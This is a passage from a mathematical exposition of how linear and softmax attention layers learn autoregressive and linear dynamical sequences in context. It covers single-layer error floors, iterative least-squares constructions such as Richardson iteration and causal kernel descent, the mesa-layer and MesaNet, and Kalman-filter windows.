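which is smallest at $p = 1/(5\sigma^2)$. The remaining error is $0.4\sigma^2$, or 40 per cent of the error from always predicting zero. A value of $p = 1/\sigma^2$ would bring the average ratio to 1 but raise the error to $10\sigma^2$, because it greatly overshoots on coordinates that start far from zero. The ratio of 1/5 is thus a symptom of the best available compromise, and by itself it makes the layer look worse than its squared error does.

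This problem does not arise in a regression prompt with independent Gaussian inputs, because each new input is a fresh draw and the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ converges to $\sigma^2 I$ regardless of the first input. A noise-free AR(1) sequence has only one random draw, at the start. Since $|\lambda_j| = 1$, coordinate $j$ keeps its initial magnitude throughout the sequence, and additional elements only repeat that magnitude.

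No setting of the weights, with any number of heads, lets a single layer of linear attention predict the next element exactly both for a sequence and for the same sequence at twice the scale. Linear attention multiplies a query, a key and a value, so doubling every element of a sequence multiplies the attention output by eight, while the correct next element only doubles. The output of a residual connection does double, but it is a fixed linear function of the current token and contains no estimate of $W$.

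### Starting vectors that work

Zheng and colleagues state that the trained layer succeeds only when $p^* C s_T/(T-1)$ approaches $s_T$ for long contexts. They call this a strong condition and give the sparse start, with one coordinate at $\pm c$ and the rest at zero, as an example of a distribution that meets it.

If only coordinate $j$ is nonzero, $C/(T-1)$ has a single nonzero entry, $c^2$, in position $j$. The fourth moment divided by the sixth is $1/c^2$, so the two factors cancel. This holds at every length from the first transition on, because a single active coordinate has no interference from others.

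This works because the magnitudes of the starting coordinates are known in advance, so training can store the correct scale. For long contexts, the condition requires $p^* s_{1,j}^2 = 1$ in every nonzero coordinate, so each coordinate must start at 0, $c$ or $-c$, with the same $c$ in every sequence. The starting vector doesn't have to be sparse, since a vector of independent random signs, with no zeros, also qualifies as the sequences grow long, except for the rare $W$ in which two eigenvalues coincide.

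The random signs are arguably the better example of learning $W$ in context. With a sparse start, the layer's estimate contains one eigenvalue and zeros elsewhere, because the sequence carries no information about the others. The prediction is perfect, but Sander and colleagues' definition of in-context learning requires the estimate to be close to $W$ as a matrix, and this estimate is not.

Zheng and colleagues simulated both kinds of start. For Gaussian starts with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2, the average ratio of predicted to true coordinates settled close to 1/5. The exact formula gives 0.19 at their training length of 100. For sparse starts with $c$ equal to 0.5, 1 and 2, they measured the squared error, and the predictions converged to the true elements. Training from random weights gave the same outcomes, so the failure on Gaussian starts does not depend on the special starting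 weights in the theorem.

### Noise and the worst-case loss

Fresh noise at every step removes the influence of the starting vector but makes the covariance depend on $W$. Cole and colleagues study scalar sequences of the form

$$s_t = w s_{t-1} + \xi_t, \qquad s_0 = 0,$$

where each $\xi_t$ is independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and $w$ lies between fixed bounds $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$ inside (0, 1). They measure success by a worst-case test loss, which for a general $W$ is

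$$L_T(\theta) = \sup_{W} \mathbb{E}\, \| \hat s_{T+1} - W s_T \|^2 .$$

The expectation is over the noise, and the supremum takes the largest error over all allowed matrices. The target is $W s_T$, the mean of the next element given the past, rather than the next element $s_{T+1}$. The noise in $s_{T+1}$ is unpredictable, so using the mean removes an error that every model shares and lets a perfect model reach zero loss. The loss measures error only at the last position because no model can do well after seeing only a few elements.

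Theorem 2 of Cole and colleagues concerns a restricted linear attention layer with parameters $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf q$. Each is a pair of numbers with size at most some bound $R$.

Even with the best weights for each context length, the worst-case error approaches a limit that is at least a positive constant as the context grows. This constant depends only on $\sigma^2$, $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$. Fitting $w$ by least squares avoids this limitation, because a long enough noisy sequence determines $w$ to any desired accuracy.

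The cause is easiest to see in the plain gradient step. As the sequence grows, the variance of its elements settles at

$$v(w) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1 - w^2} ,$$

and the average of $s_t s_{t-1}$ settles at $w\,v(w)$. The step therefore estimates $w$ as $\eta\, w\, v(w)$, which is correct only if $\eta = 1/v(w)$. At $w = 0.2$ the variance is 1.04 times that of the noise, and the right step size is $0.96/\sigma^2$. At $w = 0.9$ the variance is 5.26 times that of the noise. The step size that suits 0.2 then gives an estimate of $0.96 \times 5.26 \times 0.9 \approx 4.55$ instead of 0.9. A step size that suits 0.9 fails the other way and estimates 0.04 when $w$ is 0.2.

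### Why no choice of weights removes the error

The layer in the theorem can do more than a gradient step. Its tokens hold both $s_t$ and $s_{t-1}$, so it can also use the average of $s_t^2$, which a plain gradient step ignores. In the long-context limit, its estimate of $w$ is

$$v(w)\,(\alpha_2 + \alpha_1 w), \qquad \alpha_1 = p_1 q_2 + p_2 q_1, \qquad \alpha_2 = p_1 q_1 + p_2 q_2 .$$

The gradient step is the case $\alpha_2 = 0$. The squared prediction error is $v(w)$ times the squared difference between this estimate and $w$. (Cole and colleagues print a plus sign where the difference needs a minus, but the bound is the same because $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ can both change sign.)

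Setting the estimate equal to $w$ and multiplying by $1 - w^2$ gives the condition for zero error:

$$\sigma^2 (\alpha_2 + \alpha_1 w) = w - w^3 .$$

The left side is a straight line in $w$, and the right side is a curve that bends downwards for all positive $w$, so the two can meet there at most twice. The layer could therefore be exact if every sequence had one of two values of $w$, but with a third value the error cannot be zero everywhere. The published proof applies this to $w_{\min}$, $w_{\max}$ and their midpoint, and shows that the three resulting equations for $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ have no solution.

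The table gives the layer's long-context estimates for three choices of weights when $w$ ranges from 0.2 to 0.9.

| True $w$ | Variance divided by $\sigma^2$ | Gradient step that suits 0.2 | Weights exact at 0.2 and 0.9 | Weights with the smallest worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.55 | 1.43 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 0.77 | 2.46 | 1.82 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 4.55 | 0.90 | 1.02 |

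The weights in the last column have a worst-case squared error of about $0.076\sigma^2$, reached at 0.2, 0.77 and 0.9, compared with about $0.27\sigma^2$ for the best gradient step. The extra term helps because a sequence with high variance probably has a large $w$.

A floor of $0.076\sigma^2$ is small compared with the $\sigma^2$ that noise in the next element adds to the error of any forecast, and a narrower range of $w$ would lower the floor further. But the best layer still estimates $w$ poorly. It returns almost the same number for $w = 0.2$ as for $w = 0.55$, so a small prediction error here does not show that the layer has identified the rule.

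The floor also applies to the average error, not only the worst case. If $w$ varies over an interval, the average error can be zero only if the error is zero for almost every $w$. This is impossible because the line and the curve do not coincide almost everywhere on the interval.

### Independent inputs and a stored covariance

In regression on independent pairs, a single layer's error falls to zero as the prompt grows, and Cole and colleagues point out that this holds even for the worst task. Every task has the same input covariance, so the layer can store its inverse. For a noisy AR(1) sequence, the number the layer needs to estimate $w$ depends on $w$ itself, so the layer can't store it in advance.

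A single layer fails similarly on regression when the input covariance varies between prompts. Zhang and colleagues also trained a single linear layer on such prompts. Gradient flow still reached a global minimum of the training loss, but the trained layer remained brittle when the covariance changed. The inputs within each prompt were independent, so dependence between neighbouring elements cannot be the cause.

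The single layer fails on two kinds of AR(1) sequences because its fixed scale can't match a covariance that varies from sequence to sequence. In the noise-free sequences with Gaussian starts, the long-run covariance depends on the first element and not on $W$. In the noisy sequences, the reverse is true.

### How far the lower bound reaches

Cole and colleagues prove their bound only for scalar sequences. They expect it to hold in higher dimensions, since a diagonal $W$ with equal noise in every coordinate amounts to $d$ separate scalar problems, but they leave the proof to later work.

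The theorem also needs the bound $R$ on the weights. The proof first lets the context grow with the weights fixed, which requires fourth and sixth moments of the sequence, and then exchanges this limit with the minimization over the weights. Bounding the weights makes the convergence uniform, which justifies the exchange. The restriction is mild because the floor does not depend on $R$.

Two further restrictions simplify the layer. Its query uses only $s_T$, although the token also holds $s_{T-1}$, and the matrix after the attention (a linear stand-in for the multilayer perceptron) is the identity. Cole and colleagues expect the result to hold without these restrictions, because the prediction would still be a polynomial in the weights, while $v(w)$ is not a polynomial in $w$. They do not prove this, but the long-context calculation is short in the scalar case.

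Allowing $s_{T-1}$ in the query adds a multiple of $s_{T-1}$ to the prediction. This cannot repair a wrong multiple of $s_T$, because $s_T$ contains the latest noise $\xi_T$ and $s_{T-1}$ does not. A general matrix after the attention can also add a fixed multiple $c$ of $s_T$. The condition for zero error then becomes

$$\sigma^2(\alpha_2 + \alpha_1 w) = (w - c)(1 - w^2) .$$

The right side contains $-w^3$ for every $c$, so it is never a straight line. Adding heads doesn't help, because each head contributes a line in $w$ and a sum of lines is a line. Multiple heads were enough for perfect prediction from raw tokens in the noise-free commuting case, but there every eigenvalue had modulus 1 and every sequence started at the same known vector.

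### The missing division

Linear attention computes both sums that the least-squares estimator requires, $\sum_t s_t s_{t-1}$ and $\sum_t s_{t-1}^2$. The ratio of the first to the second tends to $w\,v(w)/v(w) = w$ for every $w$. The bound holds because the layer can add and multiply these sums but cannot divide one by the other.

The theorem does not cover softmax, which divides its scores by their sum. This division has a useful counterpart in normalised gradient descent, which rescales the gradient instead of multiplying it by a fixed step size. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) constructs softmax transformers that carry out this method, and shows that training a single layer and then applying it repeatedly produces such a transformer. However, its data are examples for linear classification, not sequences in which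 each element generates the next.

For scalar AR(1) sequences, dividing the gradient at $w = 0$ by the average of $s_t^2$ would give a usable estimate of $w$. Dividing the gradient by its own magnitude would leave only its sign, so every positive $w$ would produce the same estimate.

A single divisor is not enough for vectors. Take the noise-free sequence that starts at $(0.5, 2)$, whose coordinates have squared magnitudes 0.25 and 4. Dividing by their average, 2.125, gives multipliers of 0.12 and 1.88 where both should be 1. Each direction needs its own divisor, and when the directions differ between sequences, the layer needs the inverse of the whole state covariance. Cole and colleagues approximate this inverse by repeated multiplication and addition, which requires more layers.

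## What additional layers compute

Additional layers let linear attention approximate the inverse of the state covariance, which a single layer cannot compute. Write $\bar C$ for this covariance, averaged over the past inputs, and $\bar D$ for the matching average of $s_{t+1} s_t^\top$. The least-squares prediction is then

$$\hat W s_T = \bar D\, \bar C^{-1} s_T .$$

The model only has to compute the vector $z = \bar C^{-1} s_T$, which solves the linear system $\bar C z = s_T$, rather than the whole inverse. A final attention layer can then multiply $z$ by $\bar D$, just as a single layer multiplies $s_T$ by $\bar D$ in the gradient step.

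### Solving the system by iteration

Richardson iteration is a classical method for such systems. It starts at $z_0 = 0$ and repeats

$$z_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \alpha\,(s_T - \bar C z_{\ell-1}) .$$

Each round measures how far $\bar C z$ still is from $s_T$ and adds $\alpha$ times the difference. The error after $\ell$ rounds is

$$z - z_\ell = (I - \alpha \bar C)^\ell z ,$$

so in a direction where $\bar C$ has eigenvalue $\lambda$, every round multiplies the error by $1 - \alpha\lambda$. The method converges if this factor lies strictly between −1 and 1 in every direction.

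The first round gives $z_1 = \alpha s_T$, and $\bar D z_1$ is the prediction after one gradient step on the inner objective from $W = 0$. More generally, $\bar D z_\ell$ is exactly the prediction after $\ell$ such steps. The model can therefore take many gradient steps by updating the query, without storing an estimate of $W$.

The iteration can be slow, for example on the sequence that turns by 10 degrees per step. After four inputs, its summed covariance has eigenvalues of about 3.85 and 0.15, so those of $\bar C$ are 0.963 and 0.037. The best fixed step, $\alpha = 2$, multiplies the error along the two eigenvectors by −0.925 and 0.925 at each iteration, so a tenfold reduction takes about 30 iterations. Exact least squares needs only the first two transitions, so the iteration causes all of the delay.

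A longer context helps because the inputs spread over more directions:

| Inputs seen | Eigenvalues of $\bar C$ | Error factor per iteration | Iterations for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.963 and 0.037 | 0.925 | 30 |
| 8 | 0.854 and 0.146 | 0.709 | 7 |
| 12 | 0.708 and 0.292 | 0.416 | 3 |
| 18 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The same $\alpha$ is best in every row because the eigenvalues of $\bar C$ add up to 1 for unit vectors in the plane.

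### Depth of order log T

Cole and colleagues build a linear transformer that runs this iteration, with one layer per round. In each layer, attention computes $\alpha \bar C z$ and subtracts it from the stored $z$, and a matrix that acts on each token separately adds $\alpha s_t$. Each position runs the iteration in parallel, using the covariance of its own past. The last layer multiplies the result by $\bar D$.

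The tokens have a second empty slot because the model keeps two copies of $z$. In the last layer, the residual connection leaves the old $z$ in the prediction slot along with $\bar D z$, and the token-wise matrix uses the second copy to subtract the old $z$.

Their Theorem 1 covers the same kind of noisy sequences as their one-layer bound, but in any dimension. For long enough sequences, some linear transformer with depth of order $\log T$ has a worst-case test loss of at most a constant times $\log(T)/T$. The matrices don't have to commute, and the constant grows at most polynomially with the dimension.

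The proof separates two main sources of error. The iteration error is the gap between the transformer's prediction and exact least squares. Each iteration multiplies this error by at most $c < 1$, so its square shrinks like $c^{2L}$ after $L$ iterations. The finite-data error is the gap between the least-squares estimate and the true $W$. It is of order $\log(T)/T$, and adding layers does not reduce it because it comes from the noise in the sequence. Cole and colleagues show that sequences with nearly singular covariance become unlikely fast enough not to affect the rate.

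It is wasteful to make the iteration error much smaller than the finite-data error. Cole and colleagues therefore choose

$$L = \frac{\log T + \text{constant}}{2 \log(1/c)} ,$$

which makes the squared iteration error proportional to $1/T$.

The logarithm can hide a large constant. The proof uses cautious bounds on the eigenvalues of the covariance, which give

$$c = 1 - \frac{2(1 - w_{\max}^2)}{16d + 1 - w_{\max}^2} .$$

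The published formula has a 4 in place of the 2, which doesn't affect the rate. With $w_{\max} = 0.9$, each doubling of the sequence length requires about 15 more layers in one dimension and about 73 more in five dimensions.

The iteration itself needs far fewer layers. For scalar sequences with $w$ between 0.2 and 0.9, the long-run covariance lies between $1.04\sigma^2$ and $5.26\sigma^2$, and the best fixed step gives $c = 0.67$. Each doubling then takes about one more layer. In the long-context limit, ten iterations reduce the worst-case squared error to about $0.0014\sigma^2$, compared with $0.076\sigma^2$ for the best single layer.

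Cole and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of layers could achieve a vanishing error. Richardson iteration with a fixed step cannot, because at fixed depth its iteration error doesn't shrink as $T$ grows, but another algorithm might.

For linear attention, the one-layer argument appears to extend to any fixed depth. With fixed weights, the coefficient of $s_T$ in the long-run prediction is a polynomial in the two averages $\sigma^2/(1-w^2)$ and $\sigma^2 w/(1-w^2)$. If that polynomial has degree $n$, multiplying it by $(1-w^2)^n$ gives a polynomial in $w$ of degree at most $2n$. Multiplying the correct coefficient, $w$, by the same factor gives a polynomial of degree $2n+1$, so the two coefficients can't agree for every $w$, although a larger $n$ allows a closer fit. This is a sketch, not a full proof, and it doesn't apply to softmax attention or nonlinear perceptrons, which are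 not limited to polynomials.

### Stacking the gradient layer itself

A more obvious way to use depth is to repeat the gradient layer. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that in a causal model this gives a biased algorithm, which they expect to be slower than ordinary gradient descent.

The second gradient step requires the error of the current estimate of $W$ on every past transition. But the token at position 5 contains a prediction made from the first four transitions, and the causal mask prevents the model from updating it with later ones. A second layer at position 50 therefore combines errors from many different estimates of $W$. Richardson iteration avoids this because it uses only the original elements at past positions, which never change.

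Sander and Peyré study the repeated causal update directly and show that it can still work. Let $u_t^k$ be the prediction at position $t$ after $k$ layers. In the linear case, each layer computes

$$u_t^{k+1} = u_t^k - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{t} (s_i^\top s_t)\,\big(u_i^k - \mathbf 1_{i<t}\, s_{i+1}\big) .$$

The bracket is the prediction error at past positions and the prediction itself at the current position, because the current position has no answer yet.

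For unit vectors and $\eta = 1$, the term with $i = t$ cancels the old prediction $u_t^k$, so the new prediction at position $t$ depends only on earlier positions. Position 1 therefore reaches its final value after one layer, and position $t$ after at most $t$ layers. Sander and Peyré state their theorem for infinite depth, but in this case a depth equal to the sequence length gives the same output.

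That output follows a simple rule. It equals $W_{t-1} s_t$, where the estimate starts at $W_0 = 0$ and changes with each transition:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + (s_{t+1} - W_{t-1} s_t)\, s_t^\top .$$

This is the Kaczmarz algorithm, which satisfies one equation at a time. Each update makes the estimate fit the newest transition exactly, even if it then fits the older ones less well. The algorithm therefore differs from least squares, although it also recovers $W$ in the long run.

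Sander and Peyré prove that, for almost every orthogonal $W$ and starting vector, the estimate converges exponentially fast in the length of the sequence. For rotations in the plane, each new element multiplies the error by the cosine of the angle, so convergence is slow when the angle is small. The estimate is exact after two transitions for a 90-degree rotation, but for a 10-degree rotation it takes about 150 further elements to reduce the error tenfold, and about as many layers to compute the estimate this way.

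### From linear attention to the softmax

The same method extends to nonlinear rules. Sander and Peyré consider noise-free sequences $s_{t+1} = f(s_t)$ that start from a unit vector, where $f$ varies between sequences and is linear in some features of $s_t$. The method, which they call causal kernel descent, needs only the dot products between these features, and a kernel function computes them.

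With the kernel $e^{s_i^\top s_t}$, the weights are the exponentiated scores of ordinary attention, and dividing them by their sum gives the softmax. A stack of identical two-head layers can therefore run the method with linear, exponential or softmax attention. Their Theorem 1 says that the prediction error tends to zero as first the depth and then the sequence length go to infinity, in these cases:

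| Sequences | Attention | Speed as the sequence grows |
|---|---|---|
| $s_{t+1} = W s_t$, $W$ orthogonal | Linear | Exponential for almost every $W$ and start |
| $s_{t+1} = W s_t$, $W$ orthogonal | Exponential or softmax | No rate proved |
| Periodic sequences of unit vectors | Exponential or softmax | Exponential |

Sander and Peyré include periodic sequences because language has a finite vocabulary whose words recur. They also tried a nonlinear rotation in four dimensions, which their proofs don't cover, and the error again fell towards zero.

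The order in which depth and length go to infinity matters most for softmax attention. With linear or exponential attention, a suitable step size makes the output stop changing after $t$ layers. The softmax divides by a different sum at each position, so no single step size cancels the old prediction everywhere. For any given sequence, the predictions still converge exponentially with depth, but no one has proved that the error vanishes when depth and length grow together. Sander and Peyré conjecture that it does if depth grows faster than length.

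That would require far more layers than Cole and colleagues' $\log T$, but the settings differ too much for a direct comparison. Sander and Peyré study sequences without noise, which they name as a limitation. A rule that fits the newest transition exactly would also fit its noise, so it would need some form of averaging to work on noisy data.

### What trained stacks do

Both constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them. The best evidence that trained models use a similar algorithm comes from von Oswald and colleagues.

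They have their own version of the construction, in which early layers approximate

$$\Big( \sum_{t'<t} s_{t'} s_{t'}^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I \Big)^{-1} s_t$$

and a single gradient step then gives the prediction. The term with $\lambda$ is a regulariser, which penalises large estimates and keeps the inverse defined when the sequence is short. They prove that the approximation improves with depth, but without a rate like that of Cole and colleagues.

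The test used a model with six layers of linear attention, trained on augmented tokens. Its prediction error fell quickly with depth and came close to that of exact regularised least squares, but didn't match it. Six steps of the constructed algorithm gave almost the same error as the trained model at every context length. This comparison is fairly strict because the algorithm's settings were tuned to predict well, not to imitate the transformer.

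The trained weights were also highly regular. Von Oswald and colleagues described each head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200 and lost almost no accuracy. However, they found the resulting formula hard to interpret and couldn't match it exactly to their construction.

Von Oswald and colleagues used linear probes on the activations. One set of probes was trained to recover the next element, and another to recover the current element multiplied by the regularised inverse. Both became more accurate with depth and with context length. They conclude that the model runs a hybrid algorithm that improves the prediction while correcting for the covariance.

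Complete transformers with softmax attention, perceptrons and raw tokens gave similar results. As context length increased, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer models fell in almost the same way as the errors of the constructed algorithm after three and seven steps, respectively. When given the true nonlinear features of each element, the algorithm also described a seven-layer model well on sequences from nonlinear systems.

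Layers and steps are unlikely to match one-to-one, because the first layer of these transformers mainly copies the previous element, leaving six attention layers for seven steps. Two algorithms can also have the same average error and still make different predictions, so the probes are important supporting evidence.

A depth experiment by Sander and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that each layer performs a gradient step. They trained stacks of one to six linear attention layers, with layer normalisation, on augmented tokens. The data were 16,384 noise-free sequences of up to 50 elements in five dimensions, generated by orthogonal matrices that didn't have to commute. They compared each stack with explicit gradient descent on the inner objective, taking one step per layer and using the step size that reduced the error fastest.

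The first layers were competitive with gradient descent, but beyond three layers, gradient descent was better by orders of magnitude. Sander and colleagues don't find this surprising, because their proof that a gradient step is optimal applies only to a single layer.

Von Oswald and colleagues found a much closer match at six layers. Noise in their sequences may explain part of the difference, because it limits how accurate any prediction can be and so hides small iteration errors. Without noise, gradient descent can continue towards zero error, which makes any imperfection in the trained layers visible. The two experiments also used different reference algorithms, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

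Full transformers, with softmax attention and a perceptron in every layer, instead outperformed gradient descent at the same depth, and their error followed a similar trend. Plain gradient descent therefore does not fully explain their performance, at least on noise-free data. They may do better by adapting the step size to the sequence, which linear attention cannot easily do.

Another possibility is that the full transformers use a faster algorithm. Cole and colleagues cite proofs that deep transformers can implement Newton's method for regression. When Newton's method is used to compute the inverse, each step squares the remaining error factor, so the 10-degree example would need five steps instead of 30. Sander and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which algorithm the full transformers used.

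Training can also move a model away from a construction that already works. Sander and Peyré started a six-layer softmax transformer with the weights given by their theorem, then trained it further on 15-dimensional sequences of 100 elements. It became much more accurate, and from about the twentieth element onwards it also beat the infinitely deep version of the original construction. The trained model must therefore compute something better on these sequences than causal kernel descent, the method its initial weights implemented.

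### Solving least squares inside one layer

If the layers of a transformer approximate least squares, a layer that solves it exactly should be able to replace several of them. Von Oswald and colleagues designed such a layer, the mesa-layer. It has keys, values and queries like ordinary attention, but its output is

$$\Big( \sum_{t' \le t} v_{t'} k_{t'}^\top \Big) R_t\, q_t, \qquad R_t = \Big( \sum_{t' \le t} k_{t'} k_{t'}^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I \Big)^{-1} .$$

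Linear attention is the same formula without $R_t$. The layer avoids computing a new inverse at every position by updating the previous one:

$$R_t = R_{t-1} - \frac{R_{t-1} k_t k_t^\top R_{t-1}}{1 + k_t^\top R_{t-1} k_t} .$$

The fraction supplies the division that linear attention lacks. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, the keys are 1, 2 and 4. With a negligible regulariser, $R_t$ takes the values 1, 1/5 and 1/21. The last value is the step size that a single gradient step would have needed. On the halving sequence, the same layer computes the correct step size, 1/5376, without any change to its weights.

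In the experiments, one mesa-layer on augmented tokens did far better than one linear attention layer and slightly better than six. On raw tokens, the best model was a softmax layer followed by a mesa-layer. The softmax layer can copy the previous element, and the mesa-layer can then solve the regression. This two-layer model outperformed seven-layer transformers on every family of sequences that von Oswald and colleagues tested. So a small, fixed depth is enough in practice if a layer can invert the covariance itself.

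The main drawback was slow training. Each $R_t$ depends on the one before it, so the layer has to process positions one at a time, while ordinary attention processes them all in parallel.

Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, removed this obstacle and tested the idea on language. Their layer keeps two running sums, one of values times keys and one of keys times keys. Learned gates control how quickly the layer forgets old elements and how strongly it stores new ones. For each query, the layer then solves the linear system with the conjugate gradient method.

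Like Richardson iteration, conjugate gradient repeatedly multiplies a vector by the covariance, but it calculates a new step size and direction each time. Without rounding errors, it needs at most as many steps as there are dimensions, so the 10-degree example would take two steps instead of 30. The multiplication by the covariance has the same form as gated linear attention, so the layer can use existing code for parallel training.

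MesaNet models replace the attention layers of a transformer with this layer. At 140 million, 440 million and one billion parameters, they reached lower perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) than several recurrent models of the same design. These included Mamba2, xLSTM and DeltaNet, whose correction rule resembles the Kaczmarz update. Von Oswald and colleagues also report that MesaNet reached lower perplexity than a transformer with the same base architecture.

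The recurrent models, including MesaNet, gained most on tokens early in the text, while transformers were better on later ones. MesaNet also beat the other recurrent models on tasks that required recalling information from the context, but still did worse than transformers. It compresses earlier tokens into matrices of fixed size, whereas a transformer keeps them all available.

Computing the exact solution with $k$ conjugate gradient steps also takes roughly $k$ times as many arithmetic operations as a Mamba2 or xLSTM layer. The speed tests used 15 or 30 steps. Training and text generation were still competitive in speed, partly because moving data in memory limits generation more than arithmetic does. The layer can also stop after fewer steps when the covariance of a sequence is easier to invert.

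## Noisy observations of a hidden state

A layer that solves least squares exactly still assumes that the sequence it reads is the AR(1) process itself. Often a model sees only an imperfect measurement of that process, as when a radar measures an aircraft's position but not its velocity. A linear dynamical system describes this case:

$$x_{t+1} = W x_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^\top x_t + \nu_t .$$

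The hidden state $x_t$ has $d$ coordinates and follows a noisy AR(1) process with transition matrix $W$. The model sees only $y_t$, a linear combination of those coordinates with weights $c$, plus measurement noise $\nu_t$. Both $W$ and $c$ change from one sequence to the next. The noisy AR(1) sequences of Cole and colleagues are the special case in which the model sees the whole state without measurement noise.

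### Why one observation is not enough

Suppose there is no noise, $W$ turns the plane by 90 degrees, and the model sees only the first coordinate. Starting from $(1, 0)$, it reads

1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, …

A 0 is sometimes followed by −1 and sometimes by 1, so the last observation doesn't determine the next one, even given $W$. The last two observations do, because $y_{t+1} = -y_{t-1}$. For a rotation by any angle $\theta$, the rule is $y_{t+1} = 2\cos\theta\, y_t - y_{t-1}$, so the observations are order two even though the hidden state is order one. With $d$ hidden coordinates and no noise, the last $d$ observations are enough to determine the next one.

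Noise removes this limit. Each observation is then an unreliable measurement of the state, and older ones still help to average out the error.

### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter combines all past observations without storing them. It keeps an estimate $\hat x_t$ of the hidden state, predicts the next observation from it, and corrects the estimate by a multiple of the prediction error:

$$\hat x_{t+1} = W \hat x_t + L\,(y_t - c^\top \hat x_t) .$$

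The gain vector $L$ depends on $W$, $c$ and the noise variances, and it is larger when the measurements are more reliable. It varies at first but soon settles at a fixed value. When the system is known, the Kalman filter has the lowest mean squared error of any linear method, and of any method at all if the noise is Gaussian.

Take a single hidden number with $w = 0.9$, $c = 1$ and both noise variances equal to 1. The gain settles at 0.538, and the update becomes $\hat x_{t+1} = 0.362\,\hat x_t + 0.538\,y_t$. Substituting the same formula for $\hat x_t$, and so on backwards, gives

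$$\hat x_{t+1} = 0.538\,y_t + 0.195\,y_{t-1} + 0.071\,y_{t-2} + \dots$$

Each weight is 0.362 times the one before it, so observations from the distant past barely matter.

### Regression on a window

The same expansion works for vectors. After $s$ steps it gives

$$\hat y_{t+1} = \sum_{j=0}^{s-1} a_j\, y_{t-j} + c^\top (W - Lc^\top)^s\, \hat x_{t+1-s}, \qquad a_j = c^\top (W - Lc^\top)^j L .$$

The last term is what a forecast loses by using only the $s$ most recent observations. Under standard conditions, all eigenvalues of $W - Lc^\top$ have modulus below 1, so this term shrinks exponentially as $s$ grows. *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (Sattar, Choi et al., 2026) bounds the squared error of the truncated state estimate by a multiple of $\rho^{2s}$ with high probability, for some $\rho < 1$. If the hidden state doesn't decay, the multiple can grow with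 time, but a window of order $\log T$ is still long enough.

In the scalar example, always predicting zero gives a mean squared error of 6.26. The best forecast from one observation lowers this to 2.68, the best forecast from two lowers it to 2.51, and the Kalman filter reaches 2.48.

The coefficients $a_j$ stay the same throughout a sequence, so a model can fit them by least squares without estimating $W$, $c$ or the noise. The inner objective becomes the squared error of predicting each observation from the $s$ observations before it. Longer windows lose less information but require estimating more coefficients from the same sequence.

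The fitted coefficients do not estimate $W$. In the scalar example with a window of one, least squares tends to 0.756 instead of 0.9, because measurement noise weakens the correlation between neighbouring observations. For forecasting from $y_t$ alone, 0.756 is the right multiplier. A model can therefore learn to predict in context without satisfying Sander and colleagues' definition, which requires an estimate close to a power of $W$.

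### The best single layer for a window of one

*On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers* (Vladarean, Zhang and Sra, 2026) studies which weights let one linear attention layer predict best from such observations. For a window of one, each token holds a pair $(y_i, y_{i+1})$, and the last token is $(y_{T-1}, 0)$. The paper also shows that a linear layer with $s + 1$ heads and positional encoding can build the tokens for a window of $s$ from raw observations.

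Their Theorem 4.1 says that the lowest loss belongs to the layer that predicts

$$\hat y_T = \frac{\eta}{T-2}\, G\, y_{T-1}, \qquad G = \sum_{i=1}^{T-2} y_i y_{i+1}, \qquad \eta = \frac{(T-2)\,\mathbb E[y_{T-1}\, y_T\, G]}{\mathbb E[y_{T-1}^2\, G^2]} .$$

This is one gradient step from zero on the inner objective, with step size $\eta$. The theorem identifies the minimum but doesn't show that training reaches it.

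The theorem uses a loss on only the final prediction, so $\eta$ doesn't have to be a compromise between sequence lengths. The noise must be Gaussian, and the hidden state must not explode. $W$ must have distinct eigenvalues with probability 1, and $c$ must come from a continuous distribution independent of $W$. These last two conditions ensure that every part of the hidden state affects the observations.

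The most important assumption is that $W$ and $-W$ are equally likely. Replacing $W$ by $-W$ has the same statistical effect as flipping the sign of every second observation. A product of observations therefore averages to zero over $W$ and $-W$ whenever their positions add up to an odd number.

Besides $G$, the layer could use the sums of $y_i^2$ and $y_{i+1}^2$, but they would add error without helping the prediction. These sums measure the variance of the sequence, which is the same for $W$ and $-W$, while the correct multiplier of $y_{T-1}$ changes sign when $W$ does.

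The symmetry affects the answer, although Vladarean and colleagues describe it as a technical requirement. For the positive $w$ that Cole and colleagues study, a layer that also uses the squares beats the best gradient step.

### Why the best layer can still predict badly

In the repeating sequence 1, 0, −1, 0, every product of neighbours is zero, so the gradient step always predicts zero, whatever its step size. The sequence is perfectly predictable, but not by a rule that uses only the previous value.

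Even when one observation is informative, no single step size works for every $w$, as is also true of fully observed sequences. A layer that is optimal among single linear layers may still perform poorly if all of them do.

### Alternating zeros in longer windows

Vladarean and colleagues don't know the best weights for windows of two or more, but they show that the symmetry of $W$ puts zeros in alternate positions of the equations that any minimum must satisfy. Their Lemma 4.1 describes a family of weights, with zeros in a checkerboard pattern, that is compatible with those equations, but it doesn't prove that the best weights belong to the family.

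To test this, they trained single layers on sequences of length 30 with five hidden dimensions, for 8,000 iterations and with new systems at every iteration. With a window of two, one setting gave these query-key weights and these value weights for the prediction:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.91 & -0.01 & -2.35 \\ 0.02 & -0.78 & 0.00 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1.31 \\ -0.01 \\ -1.94 \end{pmatrix} .$$

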